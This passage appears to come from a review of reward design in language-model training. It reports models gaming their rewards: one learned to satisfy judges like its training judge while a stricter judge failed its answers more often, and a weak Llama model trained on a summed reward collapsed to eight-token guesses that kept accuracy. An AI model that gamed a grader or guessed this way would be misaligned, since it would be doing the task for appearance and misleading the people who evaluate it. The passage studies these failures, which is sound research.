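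Training on the weighted sum also widened the disagreement between the judges. Doubao-lite passed the model's answer while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and nearly half afterward. The model had apparently learned to satisfy judges similar to the one used in training.

The study also has a connection in the other direction, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the grouped criteria and graded the results. This seems to have mattered little, since appropriateness changed by less than two points when Doubao-lite wrote the criteria instead.

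Benchmarks can also fail to measure what the auxiliary reward is meant to improve. The benchmarks that Leng and colleagues used do not score length, and of the three weights they tried for the gated rewards, zero gave the highest mathematics score on every model. A developer who tuned the weights on those scores would drop the length reward. To tune a sum fairly, a developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for brevity and include both in the outcome measure. Liu and colleagues report both but do not specify an acceptable tradeoff, so their results do not establish one best setting.

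Accuracy can hide a collapse when a model is weak to begin with. Li and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the hard problems, of which it could initially solve only about 6 percent. Accuracy rose to 20.1 percent with correctness-only training, 17.9 percent with the gated reward and 17.2 percent with the equally weighted sum. The last two scores are close, but the sum-trained model's typical response was only eight tokens long, so it was guessing instead of working the problems out.
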